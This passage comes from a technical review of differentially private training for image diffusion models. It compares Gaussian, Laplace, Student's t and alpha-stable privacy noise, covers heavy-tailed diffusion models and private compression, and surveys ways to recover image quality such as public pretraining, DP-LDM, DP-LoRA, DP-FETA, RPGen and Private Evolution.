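| 0.01 | 1.58 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.44 |
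| 0.05 | 3.08 | 2.35 | 1.92 | 1.54 |
| 0.1 | impossible | 3.31 | 2.17 | 1.69 |
| 0.3 | impossible | 70 | 4.33 | 2.77 |

Hladík and Tětek report that PolyPlace can improve on Student's t by an arbitrarily large factor, and at γ = 0.3 the published bound puts the factor at 25. But most of this gap comes from loose accounting. Widening the noise also lowers its density everywhere by a constant factor, so the exact cost of the change in scale is at most γv, not γ(v + 1). The shift and the change of scale also cost the most at different outputs, so adding their two maxima overstates the total. If we instead bound the sum at each output, the standard deviation becomes

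(v + 1) / (2√((v − 2)(ε + γ)(ε − γv)))

times the smooth sensitivity. This is again the author's own calculation. It shrinks PolyPlace's advantage at γ = 0.3 from a factor of 25 to 1.6.

DP-SGD does not benefit from either distribution's tolerance for changes in scale. Clipping fixes the sensitivity at C for every dataset, so the scale of the noise reveals nothing about the data.

### Student's t noise on millions of weights

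For a gradient with many entries, it is enough for large privacy losses to be rare, and Fisher information then determines how much noise a distribution needs. For Student's t noise, variance × Fisher information is

v(v + 1) / ((v − 2)(v + 3))

This is the author's calculation from the density. It gives 2 at v = 3, the same as for Laplace noise, and 1.25 at v = 5. The value falls towards 1, the Gaussian value, as v grows.

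The central limit theorem of Dong and colleagues does not cover Student's t noise, because Student's t is not log-concave. Its conclusion still holds for independent Student's t noise if a record's change is spread thinly over many weights, because this noise meets the theorem's two other conditions. The slope and curvature of the log-density are both bounded, so each weight's privacy loss is close to a constant plus the slope times the shift. The squared slopes average to the Fisher information by the law of large numbers. The small, independent losses then add up to an approximately normal total, as they do for Laplace noise.

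The limit assumes that the noise is drawn independently for each weight, so it would not apply to the multivariate Student's t distribution, which divides a whole vector of normal values by one shared random number. With millions of weights, an attacker could estimate that number almost exactly from the output, so the protection would vary from one draw to the next.

The next table compares independent noises at ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and an L2 sensitivity of 1. The estimated standard deviation comes from the central limit argument. The proven standard deviation comes from treating every weight as if it had the steepest possible slope, as in Andersson and colleagues' formula for Laplace noise. The last column gives the size, in standard deviations, that about one draw in 1.75 million exceeds.

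| Noise | Variance × Fisher information | Estimated standard deviation | Proven standard deviation | Largest of 1.75 million draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 5 |
| Student's t, v = 10 | 1.06 | 3.8 | 9.5 | 10 |
| Student's t, v = 5 | 1.25 | 4.2 | 8.5 | 25 |
| Student's t, v = 3 | 2 | 5.3 | 9.8 | 90 |
| Laplace | 2 | 5.3 | 6.9 | 10 |

By the estimates, Student's t with v = 5 needs less noise than Laplace, although it needs more for a single number. The simple proof can't confirm this estimated advantage. Its bound is especially loose for Student's t, because the slope of the log-density is far below its maximum for most outputs.

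The estimate is not a privacy guarantee, because some records might change only a few weights. A record that changed a single weight would be well protected, since v = 5 noise of standard deviation 4.2 would limit its privacy loss to at most about 0.42. Cases in between would need a numerical check before anyone could use the smaller amount of noise. Even then, the Gaussian would need less noise.

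### Alpha-stable noise

Alpha-stable distributions are another heavy-tailed family. A parameter α, which is above 0 and at most 2, sets how heavy the tails are. The distribution is Gaussian at α = 2 and Cauchy at α = 1. The variance is infinite for every α below 2, and the mean does not exist for α of 1 or less. Among the symmetric densities, only the Gaussian and Cauchy have a known simple formula.

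The sum of independent alpha-stable values with the same α is also alpha-stable with that α, which is useful if several hospitals each add noise before combining their results. Gaussian noise also has this property, but Laplace and Student's t noise generally do not.

*Heavy-Tailed Privacy* (Zawacki and Abed, 2025) proves that symmetric alpha-stable noise with 1 ≤ α < 2 gives pure DP. The density is positive everywhere, so the privacy loss is finite over any bounded range of outputs. In the tails the density falls like 1/|x|^(α+1), so the effect of a fixed shift shrinks and the loss approaches zero. The proof shows that a finite ε exists but doesn't give its value. For Cauchy noise (α = 1) of scale c, the paper derives an exact formula, which is close to ε = Δ/c when c is large. For other values of α, it calculates ε numerically.

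They conclude that there is little reason to use Gaussian noise instead, because at α = 1.999 the average absolute error is only 0.04% higher than for a Gaussian and the guarantee is pure DP. But they compare the errors at the same noise scale, not at the same ε. As α approaches 2 at a fixed scale, the largest privacy loss rises without limit, since it is infinite for the Gaussian, so the 0.04% doesn't measure how much pure DP increases the error at a chosen ε. For data with many dimensions, their proof multiplies the largest loss for one number by the number of dimensions, so it doesn't avoid the growth in noise under pure DP.

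### Private training without clipping

Şimşekli, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues (2024), in *Differential Privacy of Noisy (S)GD under Heavy-Tailed Perturbations*, gave the first DP guarantee for gradient descent with alpha-stable noise. The guarantee holds for 1 < α ≤ 2, where α = 2 is Gaussian noise, and doesn't require gradient clipping. With n records, training satisfies (0, δ)-DP with δ of order log(n)/n, regardless of the number of steps.

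The guarantee replaces clipping with assumptions about the loss:

- The gradient may change at most in proportion to a change in the weights, and its dependence on the data may grow at most in proportion to the size of the weights.
- Far from the origin, the loss must rise steeply enough to pull the weights back.
- The data must be bounded, at least with high probability.
- Training must use either very large batches or a loss for which some single setting of the weights gives a zero gradient on every possible record.

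One record's influence on a step can then grow with the weights, but the pull towards the centre makes very large weights unlikely. A deep denoiser is unlikely to meet the first condition, because it multiplies the weights of successive layers and its gradient can grow faster than the weights.

When ε = 0, the strength of the guarantee depends entirely on δ. Even δ = 1/n allows a hospital to publish one random patient's scan, and log(n)/n is larger than 1/n. In their experiments, Şimşekli and colleagues used δ = 0.1 with 30,000 records and δ = 0.25 with 100,000. A hospital could publish each scan in full with probability 0.1 and still satisfy the first of these guarantees.

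The experiments fitted linear and logistic regressions with ten weights to synthetic data. For linear regression, the required noise scale rose from 0.02 for Gaussian noise to 0.05 at α = 1.6, and test error rose too, although results were similar for α above 1.8. For logistic regression, heavier tails made no clear difference. These results are weak evidence about a network with millions of weights, especially since the bound on δ grows with the number of weights.

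*Rényi Differential Privacy for Heavy-Tailed SDEs via Fractional Poincaré Inequalities* (Dupuis, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues, 2025) gives the order of that earlier bound on δ as d^((1+α)/2)/n, where d is the number of weights and n the number of training images. At α = 1.5, with 1.75 million weights and 60,000 images, this is about 1,000 before constants, and a δ above 1 gives no privacy guarantee.

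Their own bounds depend on d much less, but they bring back clipping or some other limit on the gradients. They use Rényi DP, which limits an exponential average of the privacy loss to κ at a chosen order β. It implies (ε, δ)-DP with ε = κ + ln(1/δ)/(β − 1). They study an idealised, continuous form of training that adds both Gaussian and alpha-stable noise, and prove, for β of at least 2, that

κ ≤ β · S² · T / (2σ²n²)

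where S is the largest possible difference between two records' gradients, T is the training time and σ is the strength of the Gaussian noise. The strength of the heavy-tailed noise doesn't appear in this bound, so adding it earns no formal privacy here. Under a further assumption, called a fractional Poincaré inequality, they replace this with a bound that doesn't grow with T. It limits how much any function of the weights can vary, given how much it changes when the weights jump. Gaussian analyses usually rely on a stronger inequality that may fail with heavy tails.

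With alpha-stable noise alone, κ grows as d^(1−α/2), which is a factor of 36 for α = 1.5 and 1.75 million weights. The bound also contains a quantity that may depend on d and T. Dupuis and colleagues obtain the same 1/n² rate as earlier work on Gaussian noise. So heavy-tailed training can be private, but none of these results shows that it needs less noise.

### What rare, huge values do to training

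DP-SGD works partly because the noise cancels over many steps. Averaging Gaussian noise over the 4,400 steps of Dockhorn and colleagues' MNIST runs reduces its standard deviation by a factor of 66. Student's t noise with v above 2 shrinks by the same factor because its variance is finite. Alpha-stable noise shrinks only by a factor of T^(1−1/α) over T steps, or 16 at α = 1.5, because a few huge values dominate the average.

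The damage depends on how the trainer draws the noise. If each weight gets independent noise with α = 1.5, the largest of 1.75 million values is typically about 8,000 times the noise scale, and one such value could ruin a layer of the denoiser. Şimşekli and colleagues instead use noise that is equally likely to point in any direction. An extreme draw then enlarges the noise on all the weights at once, so a single step could undo much of the earlier training.

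The Adam optimiser can soften the effect. With its usual settings, it moves a weight by only about three times the learning rate in the first step after one enormous gradient, and by roughly 30 times the learning rate in total as its momentum fades. Its updates to that weight are then much smaller for thousands of steps, because it divides each update by a running average of past gradient sizes. The trainer could also cut off extreme entries after adding the noise. This is post-processing, so it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, but it discards some of the gradient along with the noise.

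### No direct test on image diffusion models

No published study appears to have trained image diffusion models privately with Gaussian, Laplace and Student's t noise and compared their images at the same privacy budget. Papers on Student's t diffusion models change the diffusion noise, not the privacy noise. The closest evidence comes from Rinberg and colleagues' experiments with classifiers, in which no other distribution in the family they studied beat Gaussian noise. That family doesn't include Student's t.

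The Fisher information figures suggest that, at the same privacy, Student's t noise with v = 5 would need a standard deviation about 12% larger than Gaussian noise. Since the noise multiplier is roughly proportional to 1/ε, training with this noise at ε = 1 would be about as noisy as Gaussian training at ε = 0.89. For Laplace noise or Student's t with v = 3, the equivalent Gaussian ε would be about 0.71. These estimates assume that only the variance matters, so extreme noise values could make the real results worse.

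The first difference would be hard to detect, because classifier accuracy in Gong and colleagues' benchmark can vary by five points or more between runs of the same method. A useful test would need several runs per noise type, separate tuning for each, and a tight privacy calculation for Student's t noise that accounts for random batches. Under the simple proven bound, Student's t at v = 5 would need more than twice as much noise as the Gaussian, so the test results would mostly reflect how loose the bound is.

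## What happens when the diffusion process itself uses heavier-tailed noise?

Some diffusion models replace the Gaussian diffusion noise with Student's t or alpha-stable noise. Their designers do this to capture rare events, such as extreme rainfall, not to protect privacy.

### Student's t diffusion

In *Heavy-Tailed Diffusion Models*, Pandey, Pathak and colleagues (2024) aimed to generate weather maps with realistic extremes. They suspected that Gaussian noise was the obstacle, because in many dimensions nearly all Gaussian noise images have about the same length. Their method changes the noising step, the denoising step and the loss.

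The noising step produces

x = x₀ + σ · n / √κ

where n is an image of standard normal noise and κ is the average of v squared standard normal values. This gives Student's t noise with v degrees of freedom. The whole image shares one κ, so an extreme draw makes the noise stronger everywhere at once. At v = 3, about one noise image in a hundred is more than five times as strong as the nominal level σ.

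In the denoising step, the ideal distribution of the next, slightly cleaner image is also Student's t, but with v + d degrees of freedom, where d is the number of values in the image. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values, so each step is almost Gaussian. The heavy tail survives in the size of the step's noise, which the exact formula multiplies by

√((v + ‖x − x₀‖²/σ²) / (v + d))

If the noise in x is unusually strong, this factor makes the noise in the next step equally strong. Pandey and colleagues leave the factor out to simplify training.

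The usual loss comes from the KL divergence, which has no simple formula for Student's t distributions. A related measure, the γ-power divergence, does have one, and using it instead again gives the squared error between the denoiser's guess and the clean image. Switching an existing program to Student's t noise can therefore require changing as few as two lines of code.

They tested the method on an archive of high-resolution US weather forecasts, using maps of vertical wind speed and of the liquid water in a column of air. The table compares generated maps with test data. Tail mismatch is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions in the tails, and kurtosis measures how heavy the tails are. Lower values are better in every column.

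| Model | Water, tail mismatch | Water, kurtosis error | Wind, tail mismatch | Wind, kurtosis error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (EDM) | 0.991 | 45.35 | 0.978 | 5.01 |
| Gaussian, transformed data | 0.950 | 1.70 | 0.763 | 0.23 |
| Gaussian, adjusted noise levels | 0.522 | 0.31 | 0.648 | 0.40 |
| Student's t, v = 3 | 0.114 | 0.54 | 0.286 | 0.52 |
| Student's t, v = 5 | 0.888 | 5.73 | 0.774 | 3.22 |
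| Student's t, v = 7 | 0.908 | 4.57 | 0.622 | 2.55 |

With v = 3, Student's t noise matched the tails much better than any Gaussian version, although the Gaussian model with adjusted noise levels had a lower kurtosis error. With v = 5, the Student's t model did worse than the adjusted Gaussian model on every measure in the table, so the gain depends on choosing v well.

Pandey and colleagues also predicted each map one hour ahead. With v = 3, the score for the whole range of predicted wind speeds improved slightly, from 0.304 to 0.295, but the typical forecast error rose from 0.664 to 0.734.

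Good results with Student's t noise on extreme rainfall are little evidence that it would help a generator produce rare kinds of image. Weather maps can contain extreme values, whereas the pixels of a photograph have a fixed range. A scan of a rare tumour is unusual because of its content, and its pixel values may be ordinary.

Wakatsuki and Shimazaki (2026), in *Self-Regulating Annealing in Heavy-Tailed Diffusion Models*, put the missing factor back into a random sampler. They tested it on single numbers drawn from a Student's t distribution with v = 3, using a threshold that 0.1% of the true values exceed. Only 0.0056% of the Gaussian model's samples exceeded it, compared with 0.123% of the new sampler's and 0.131% of those from Pandey and colleagues' deterministic sampler. Without the factor, none of the random sampler's ten million draws exceeded the threshold. The test favoured Student's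 t because the data had the same kind of tails as the noise.

### Alpha-stable noise

Denoising Lévy Probabilistic Models (DLPM), which Shariatian, Şimşekli and Durmus published in 2025, add alpha-stable noise at every step. As with Gaussian noise, a single formula can take a clean image directly to any noise level. Each sample of alpha-stable noise is a Gaussian noise image multiplied by a random number. Once these multipliers are fixed for all the steps, the remaining noise is Gaussian, so the model can be trained almost as usual. Shariatian and colleagues reported better coverage of the tails of the data distribution and suggested that the method also helps with rare classes of image.

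### Do heavy tails make learning harder?

In *Do Heavy Tails Help Diffusion?*, Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Ocello (2026) dispute these benefits. They derive error bounds for DLPM and for a Gaussian diffusion model on heavy-tailed data, and split each bound into two parts.

The first part is the initialisation error, which arises because generation starts from pure noise but the noising process never completely erases a real image. This error shrinks exponentially with T, the length of the noising process, for DLPM but only as 1/√T for the Gaussian model. The second part is the training error, which comes from an imperfect network and limited data. In the DLPM bound it grows in proportion to T, so a longer process reduces the initialisation error but allows more training error. In the Gaussian bound, the training error does not grow with T.

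Neither difference is clearly due to the heavier tails. Cherkaoui and colleagues attribute the faster start to DLPM's noise schedule, which shrinks the image while adding noise, whereas their Gaussian model only adds noise. The starting error is also exponentially small in Chen and colleagues' bound for a Gaussian process that shrinks the image.

Cherkaoui and colleagues show that errors can add up over T steps with an example in which each step sends a small share of the still-correct samples to a wrong state they never leave. If the share is 0.1%, about 63% of the samples are wrong after 1,000 steps. But this could happen in any step-by-step generator, including a Gaussian one. Their Gaussian bound treats time as continuous, so it does not include the number of steps. They acknowledge that the two bounds do not determine which model has the smaller actual error.

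Yu and Yu (2026), in *Diffusion Models with Heavy-Tailed Targets*, prove that Gaussian diffusion learns data with exponential tails about as fast as data with lighter tails, apart from logarithmic factors. This result covers photographs, because their pixel values are bounded. The guarantee is weaker for data whose tails fall off only as a power of the distance. For one-dimensional data with smoothness 2 on Yu and Yu's scale and tails like those of Student's t with v = 3, ten times as many records divide the error bound by about 2.0, compared with 2.5 for exponential tails. Gaussian diffusion can still learn such data, but it needs more examples. Yu and Yu don't analyse heavy-tailed diffusion noise, so their result doesn't show whether it would need fewer.

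### The experiments against heavy tails

Cherkaoui and colleagues compared DLPM and Student's t diffusion with three Gaussian methods. Their data included artificial heavy-tailed records of 150 numbers each, hourly rainfall in 150 US cities, and the sizes of US wildfires.

They also ran both heavy-tailed models with every network weight set to zero, so that the output depended only on the sampling procedure. On the artificial data, the trained Student's t model matched the tails hardly any better than its zero-weight version. A model can evidently produce realistic tails because its noise has them, without learning much about the data. On wildfire sizes, where each record is a single number, training clearly helped both models.

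The amount of data mattered as well. In a separate test with 5, 30 and 50 dimensions, DLPM fitted the data worse than Gaussian diffusion when there were 1,000 training records or fewer. With 10,000 records, DLPM was better in 5 and 30 dimensions but still worse in 50.

The test closest to image generation used 15,657 CIFAR-100 photographs, with ten times as many images in the largest class as in the smallest. Generated images were counted if a classifier confidently assigned them to one of the 20 rarest classes and they resembled real images of that class. The table gives this count as a percentage of the count for real images. It also gives the mismatch between the class shares of generated and real images.

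| Model | Diffusion noise | Rare-class recovery | Mismatch in class shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | Gaussian | 56.3% | 59.4 points |
| DDIM | Gaussian | 46.5% | 56.2 points |
| Linear flow | Gaussian | 21.1% | 64.6 points |
| DLPM | Alpha-stable, α = 1.8 | 11.3% | 82.4 points |
| Student's t | Student's t, v = 2.2 | 5.6% | 80.1 points |

DDPM and DDIM here are two samplers for the same trained network. DDPM is random, and DDIM is deterministic. Linear flow is a related method that learns to move noise to data along straight paths.

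Heavy-tailed noise did much worse, but the counts are small. Only 71 of the 1,958 real images passed the classifier's test, so the percentages correspond to 40 images for DDPM and 4 for Student's t. Cherkaoui and colleagues trained each network once, and all were small two-layer transformers that reproduced the class shares badly. They also fixed v at 2.2, close to 2, where the variance becomes infinite, whereas Pandey and colleagues got their best diffusion results on tails at v = 3. A larger, better-tuned Student's t model might do better, but this experiment doesn't support the idea that heavy-tailed noise helps with rare kinds of image.

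Cherkaoui and colleagues also reran one of the original DLPM experiments and could not reproduce its ranking of results. At α = 1.9, the original code did better than the original paper had reported, with a tail error of 0.003 instead of 0.132.

### Why heavier-tailed diffusion noise is not private

Changing the shape of the diffusion noise does not give a DP guarantee. However heavy the tails are, the objection to dp-promise still applies, because the training loss uses the clean image. A guarantee would still require bounded sensitivity and a full account of the privacy loss.

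Training a Student's t diffusion model with DP-SGD could provide a privacy guarantee, since DP-SGD's guarantee doesn't depend on the diffusion noise. But DP-SGD already makes learning harder, and the results of Cherkaoui and colleagues suggest that heavy-tailed diffusion noise may make it harder still when data are scarce. They did not test private training.

### Laplace steps in private image compression

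Flamich, Güner and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Differentially Private Data Compression via Diffusion and Stochastic Codes*, do use the noise in a diffusion process as privacy noise. Their system, DP-DiPP, compresses a single private image so that its owner can send it to someone they don't trust. It works as follows:

1. The sender and receiver start from the same static, which they generate from a shared random seed.
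2. At each step, both use a diffusion model to generate the same list of candidates for the next, slightly less noisy image.
3. The sender picks a candidate at random, favouring those that fit the private image, and transmits only its number.
4. When the privacy budget runs out, the receiver's diffusion model removes the remaining noise as post-processing.

Someone could learn more from the transmitted numbers than from the noisy image, so the sender needs a special code to choose them. If the noise in a step satisfies pure ε-DP, this code guarantees 2αε-DP for the transmitted number. Here α is a setting above 1 (Flamich and colleagues use 2) and is unrelated to the α of alpha-stable noise. Ordinary diffusion steps use Gaussian noise, which does not satisfy pure ε-DP for any finite ε, so the guarantee would not apply to them.

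They therefore replace the Gaussian noise in each step with Laplace noise of scale b = σ/√2, which has the same variance. This keeps the noise at the level used in the denoiser's Gaussian training.

Going from noise level t to a lower level s uses a privacy budget of

ε = 6α · √(2(SNR(s) − SNR(t))) · 2

per pixel. SNR is the squared ratio of the picture's strength to the noise, the 6 combines three colour values with the code's factor of 2, and the final 2 is the range of a colour value. The budgets of successive steps add up.

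With α = 2, a single step that used the whole privacy budget would leave noise with a standard deviation of about 34/ε on each colour value, relative to a full-strength picture. The colour values span a range of only 2, and the standard deviation would be 34 at ε = 1, 2.1 at ε = 16 and 0.13 at ε = 256. Splitting the same reduction in noise over several steps uses more budget, so the real noise is larger for the same budget.

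This guarantee, like the single-pixel one that Patel and colleagues suggest, limits only what the receiver can learn about one pixel's colour when the rest of the image is held fixed. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so ε = 1 per pixel becomes ε = 1,024 for the whole image.

Flamich and colleagues tested DP-DiPP on CIFAR-10 at per-pixel privacy budgets of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256. At each budget, they trained a classifier on 5,000 privatised images and measured its accuracy on another 5,000. For comparison, they added Laplace noise directly to the pixels and saved the result as a PNG file. DP-DiPP reached about the same accuracy at the same budget, with files 10 to 30 times smaller. The researchers report no FID or other direct measure of image quality.

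They also compared Laplace steps with Gaussian steps that ended at the same noise level but had no privacy guarantee. Accuracy was nearly the same, so the shape of the noise seems to have little effect on the denoiser. This may be because the noise from several Laplace steps adds up to something closer to a Gaussian.

The private Laplace version needed about twice as many bits. Flamich and colleagues trace most of the increase to the KL divergence between the sender's distribution and the model's guess. For a small difference of δ standard deviations, the divergence is about δ² with Laplace noise and δ²/2 with Gaussian noise. The same factor of two makes Laplace noise less efficient than Gaussian noise for privacy in high dimensions.

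Laplace noise suits a per-pixel guarantee better than a whole-image one, because a pixel has only three colour values. Without the special code, at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, a process with one or two steps needs less Laplace noise than Gaussian noise for the same privacy, but a process with three or more steps needs more. Flamich and colleagues leave for future work a version of their code that allows a positive δ and could therefore use Gaussian steps.

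The diffusion model in these experiments was trained on CIFAR-10's training images without DP, so the guarantee protects the image that the sender compresses but not those training images.

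## How much of the lost quality can be recovered at the same privacy budget?

Much of the lost quality can be recovered, mostly by using public images. In the benchmark by Gong and colleagues, Dockhorn and colleagues' method (DPDM) has an FID of 110.1 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 10. PrivImage, which first trains the same kind of diffusion model on public photographs, has an FID of 13.1. Methods that use no public images recover less on CIFAR-10 but come close on digits and medical images.

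### Starting from public images

Public pretraining trains the network normally on images that need no protection, before DP-SGD adapts it to the private ones. The privacy noise in each step stays the same size, but the network can already draw edges, textures and common objects, so private training has less to change.

Ghalebikesabi, Berrada and colleagues introduced this approach for diffusion models in 2023. They pretrained a network of more than 80 million weights on ImageNet, then adapted all the weights to the private images. *DP-LDMs* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) reports the network's FID on CIFAR-10 as 9.8 at ε = 10, 15.1 at ε = 5 and 25.2 at ε = 1. Dockhorn and colleagues had scored 97.7 at ε = 10 with a network of under 2 million weights. At the same noise multiplier, the noise vector added to the larger network's gradient is almost seven times as long, but the network's better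 starting point evidently outweighed the extra noise.

The benchmark separates the effect of pretraining from that of network size. Its PDP-Diffusion entry is Ghalebikesabi and colleagues' method applied to a network with 3.8 million weights, and without pretraining it is identical to DPDM. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Pretraining images | FID, ε = 10 | Recall, ε = 10 | Accuracy, ε = 10 | Accuracy, ε = 1 |
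|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPDM | none | 110.1 | 0.04 | 36.8% | 28.9% |
| PDP-Diffusion | all of ImageNet | 18.4 | 0.66 | 70.1% | 59.3% |
| PrivImage | selected ImageNet classes | 13.1 | 0.63 | 78.4% | 74.5% |

Pretraining restored most of the missing variety and helped more than raising the privacy budget tenfold. PrivImage at ε = 1 had twice the accuracy of DPDM at ε = 10.

CIFAR-10 is a favourable test, though. Gong and colleagues matched its ten classes to 50 of ImageNet's 1,000, so the network had already been pretrained on labelled pictures of almost everything in the private data. A hospital usually can't arrange that for its scans.

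### Choosing the public images privately

PrivImage, which Li and colleagues published in 2024, spends a little of the privacy budget on finding public images that resemble the private ones:

1. The trainer trains a classifier on the public images.
2. The classifier labels every private image, and the trainer counts how often each label occurs.
3. The trainer adds Gaussian noise to the counts.
4. The trainer pretrains the diffusion model on public images chosen to fit the noisy counts.
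5. DP-SGD adapts the model to the private images with the rest of the budget.

If each private image gets one label, adding or removing an image changes one count by 1. The noise can therefore be large compared with 1 and still small compared with counts in the thousands.

Gong and colleagues tested how much the choice of pretraining images matters by pretraining PDP-Diffusion on different parts of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 10, accuracy was 78.9% with the matching 5% of classes, 70.1% with all of ImageNet, and 53.8% with a random 5%. Adding another random 5% to the matching classes lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 73.7%, so irrelevant images reduced accuracy even when the relevant ones were still included.

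Pretraining PrivImage without labels also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 34.4 points. The researchers suggest that pretraining with labels strengthens the link between a label and its picture, so private training only has to adjust that link.

### Training fewer weights

The length of the privacy noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights being trained. Freezing most of a pretrained network shortens it, because the frozen weights get no noise.

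Liu and colleagues' DP-LDM runs the diffusion process on compressed images, as Stable Diffusion does. They pretrain the compression network and the denoiser on public images. On the private images, they train only the part of the denoiser that encodes the label or prompt and its attention modules, the layers that let each part of a picture use information from other parts or from the prompt. The attention modules hold about 10% of the weights, so the noise vector is about a third as long as it would be if all the weights were trained.

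Which weights they trained mattered a great deal. The table gives the FID on CIFAR-10 for different parts of the denoiser.

| Part trained | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention modules | 22.9 | 13.4 | 8.4 |
| Output blocks | 57.2 | 48.3 | 45.8 |
| Input blocks | 70.4 | 56.9 | 54.2 |
| Residual blocks | 149.7 | 127.7 | 105.5 |

The residual blocks contain the image features from pretraining, and Liu and colleagues suspect that noisy training damages them. When those blocks were also trained, the FID was about as bad as DPDM's without pretraining. The FID of 8.4 also depends on training only the later attention modules, since training all 16 raised it to 25.8.

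DP-LDM does modestly better than training every weight. Its FIDs were 8.4 at ε = 10 and 22.9 at ε = 1, compared with 9.8 and 25.2 for Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, who trained every weight. The gain disappears in Gong and colleagues' benchmark, where a version of DP-LDM without compression got an FID of 19.8 and an accuracy of 69.9% on CIFAR-10, almost the same as PDP-Diffusion. The benchmark's networks were already small, so freezing weights removed less noise.

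The saving in computation is clearer. Liu and colleagues pretrained for 192 hours, then trained privately on CIFAR-10 for 15 hours on one graphics processor. They cite 1,250 hours for Ghalebikesabi and colleagues' method on different hardware.

### DP-LoRA

Tsai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, train even fewer weights. Their method, DP-LoRA, uses low-rank adaptation, which freezes a weight matrix W and adds a correction made from two thin matrices:

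W′ = W + AB

If W is 512 by 512, it has 262,144 entries. At rank 16, A is 512 by 16 and B is 16 by 512, so together they have 16,384 entries and the noise is a quarter as long. Tsai and colleagues add such corrections to the attention matrices and to the projection layers that follow them. For 64 by 64 pixel faces from CelebA, they train 479,000 of 120 million weights, so the noise is about one sixteenth as long as it would be if they trained the whole network.

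On these faces, DP-LoRA had an FID of 8.4 at ε = 10 and 12.0 at ε = 1, compared with 14.3 and 21.1 for DP-LDM. But Liu and colleagues had also tried low-rank corrections and found them slightly worse than training whole attention modules. On the same faces at ε = 10, their low-rank corrections gave an FID of 16.0 with a rank of 64 and 22.6 with a rank of 1.

Tsai and colleagues' own experiments largely explain the disagreement:

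| DP-LoRA version | FID, ε = 10 | FID, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 8, 5 passes of pretraining | 14.0 | 20.2 |
| Rank 16, 40 passes of pretraining | 11.2 | 14.3 |
| The same, with projection layers | 8.4 | 12.1 |

With short pretraining, DP-LoRA performed about as well as DP-LDM. Most of its advantage appeared only with longer public pretraining and corrections to the projection layers. Those corrections add trainable weights, so a shorter noise vector can't be the main reason for the advantage.

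Training too few weights also limits what the model can learn. Tsai and colleagues tried textual inversion, which freezes Stable Diffusion and learns only the numerical code for a new word in the prompt. On 512 by 512 face images, the FID was 72.6 at ε = 1 and 48.9 at ε = 10, but still 41.1 without privacy noise.

They also noticed that DP-LoRA generated women's faces much better than men's. They attribute this to the data containing more women than men, which fits the expectation that private training works less well for smaller groups.

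### Learning the easy features first

A trainer without suitable public images can make a substitute from the private ones. Li, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *From Easy to Hard*, call their method DP-FETA. It works as follows:

1. The trainer draws a random group of private images from one class, scales down any image whose length exceeds a limit, and averages the group.
2. The trainer adds Gaussian noise to the average. One image has little influence on it, so a little noise is enough.
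3. The trainer repeats this to get 50 average images for MNIST or 500 for CelebA.
4. The diffusion model trains on randomly altered copies of the averages. This is post-processing, so it can go on for as long as the trainer likes.
5. DP-SGD trains the model on the private images themselves.

An average digit is a blurred but recognisable outline, and an average face has eyes and a mouth in roughly the right places. The model learns these features from nearly clean pictures instead of from noisy gradients.

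The averages use some of the privacy budget, so DP-SGD has to add more noise. On MNIST at ε = 1, releasing 50 averages raised the noise multiplier from 12.8 to 13.2, and classifier accuracy rose from 94.1% to 96.5%. With 1,250 averages the multiplier was 40.0, and accuracy fell to 93.3%.

DP-FETA improved the FID on MNIST at ε = 1 from 23.4 to 8.5, or to 8.2 in a version that uses each pixel's most common value instead of its average. The FID improved from 77.1 to 41.5 on CelebA, but only from 57.1 to 52.8 on Camelyon. Averaging works best when the images in a class look alike, and the average of many Camelyon tissue samples is almost uniformly pink.

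FETA-Pro, the 2026 successor described in *From Easy to Hard++*, adds a stage of intermediate difficulty. After training on the average images, it continues:

1. The trainer converts each private image into random Fourier features, the same sines and cosines that DP-MERF uses, and releases their noisy average.
2. A small generator, which makes a picture in one pass, trains until the average features of its pictures match the noisy ones.
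3. The diffusion model trains on that generator's pictures, which have more texture than the average images.
4. DP-SGD trains the diffusion model on the private images with the remaining budget.

The separate generator is necessary because the released features describe clean images, while a diffusion model trains on noisy ones. When the researchers trained the diffusion model directly on the features, its FID on MNIST at ε = 1 was 36.5, no better than DPDM's 36.1. With the generator, the FID was 8.0.

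Changing only how the budget was split between the stages, with the total fixed at ε = 1, moved accuracy on Fashion-MNIST between 73.7% and 83.4%. The best splits gave the least budget to average images, more to Fourier features and the most to DP-SGD. The researchers advise this ranking for new datasets, but a hospital that tried many splits on its own scans would use up privacy budget in the search.

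### Making the weights tolerate noise

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *RPGen*, leave the noise alone and try to make the network less sensitive to it. They choose public images much as PrivImage does, then change the pretraining. For each batch, they look for the small change Δ to the weights θ that raises the loss the most:

max L(θ + Δ) over all Δ of length at most γ

The method pretrains the model on public images, computing each gradient at disturbed weights and applying it to the original ones. Repeating this favours weights around which the loss is flat. The harm from random noise depends on the curvature of the loss, so DP-SGD should reduce quality less when it starts from flatter weights. The pretraining uses none of the privacy budget because the images are public.

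RPGen had a 20% lower FID and 5.5% higher accuracy than the best competing method, averaged over CIFAR-10 and CelebA at ε = 1, 5 and 10. Small disturbances helped, but training no longer converged well when γ was above 0.5.

Choosing which public images to pretrain on also improved image quality a lot. Pretraining on 5% of ImageNet's classes gave an FID nearly half that of pretraining on all of them.

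However, the class selection on CelebA looks poorly tuned. Wang, Peng and colleagues add noise with a standard deviation of 5,300 to each of 1,000 class counts and keep the 50 highest. Noise alone would push about 50 classes above 8,700, but at most 18 classes can have true counts that high, because there are only 162,770 faces. Most of the 50 classes would therefore be selected by chance. A standard deviation of 100 would make the selection far more accurate and still use well under 1% of the privacy budget at ε = 1, measured by μ², which adds up across Gaussian releases.

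### Selecting pictures instead of training on gradients

Private Evolution, by Lin and colleagues, avoids gradients altogether. It needs only a public image generator that can make new pictures and variations of a given picture, so it also works with commercial generators whose weights are secret. One round goes as follows:

1. The generator produces a set of candidate pictures.
2. Each private image votes for the candidate most similar to it.
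3. The program adds noise to the vote counts.
4. The program keeps the candidates with the most noisy votes, and the generator makes variations of them.

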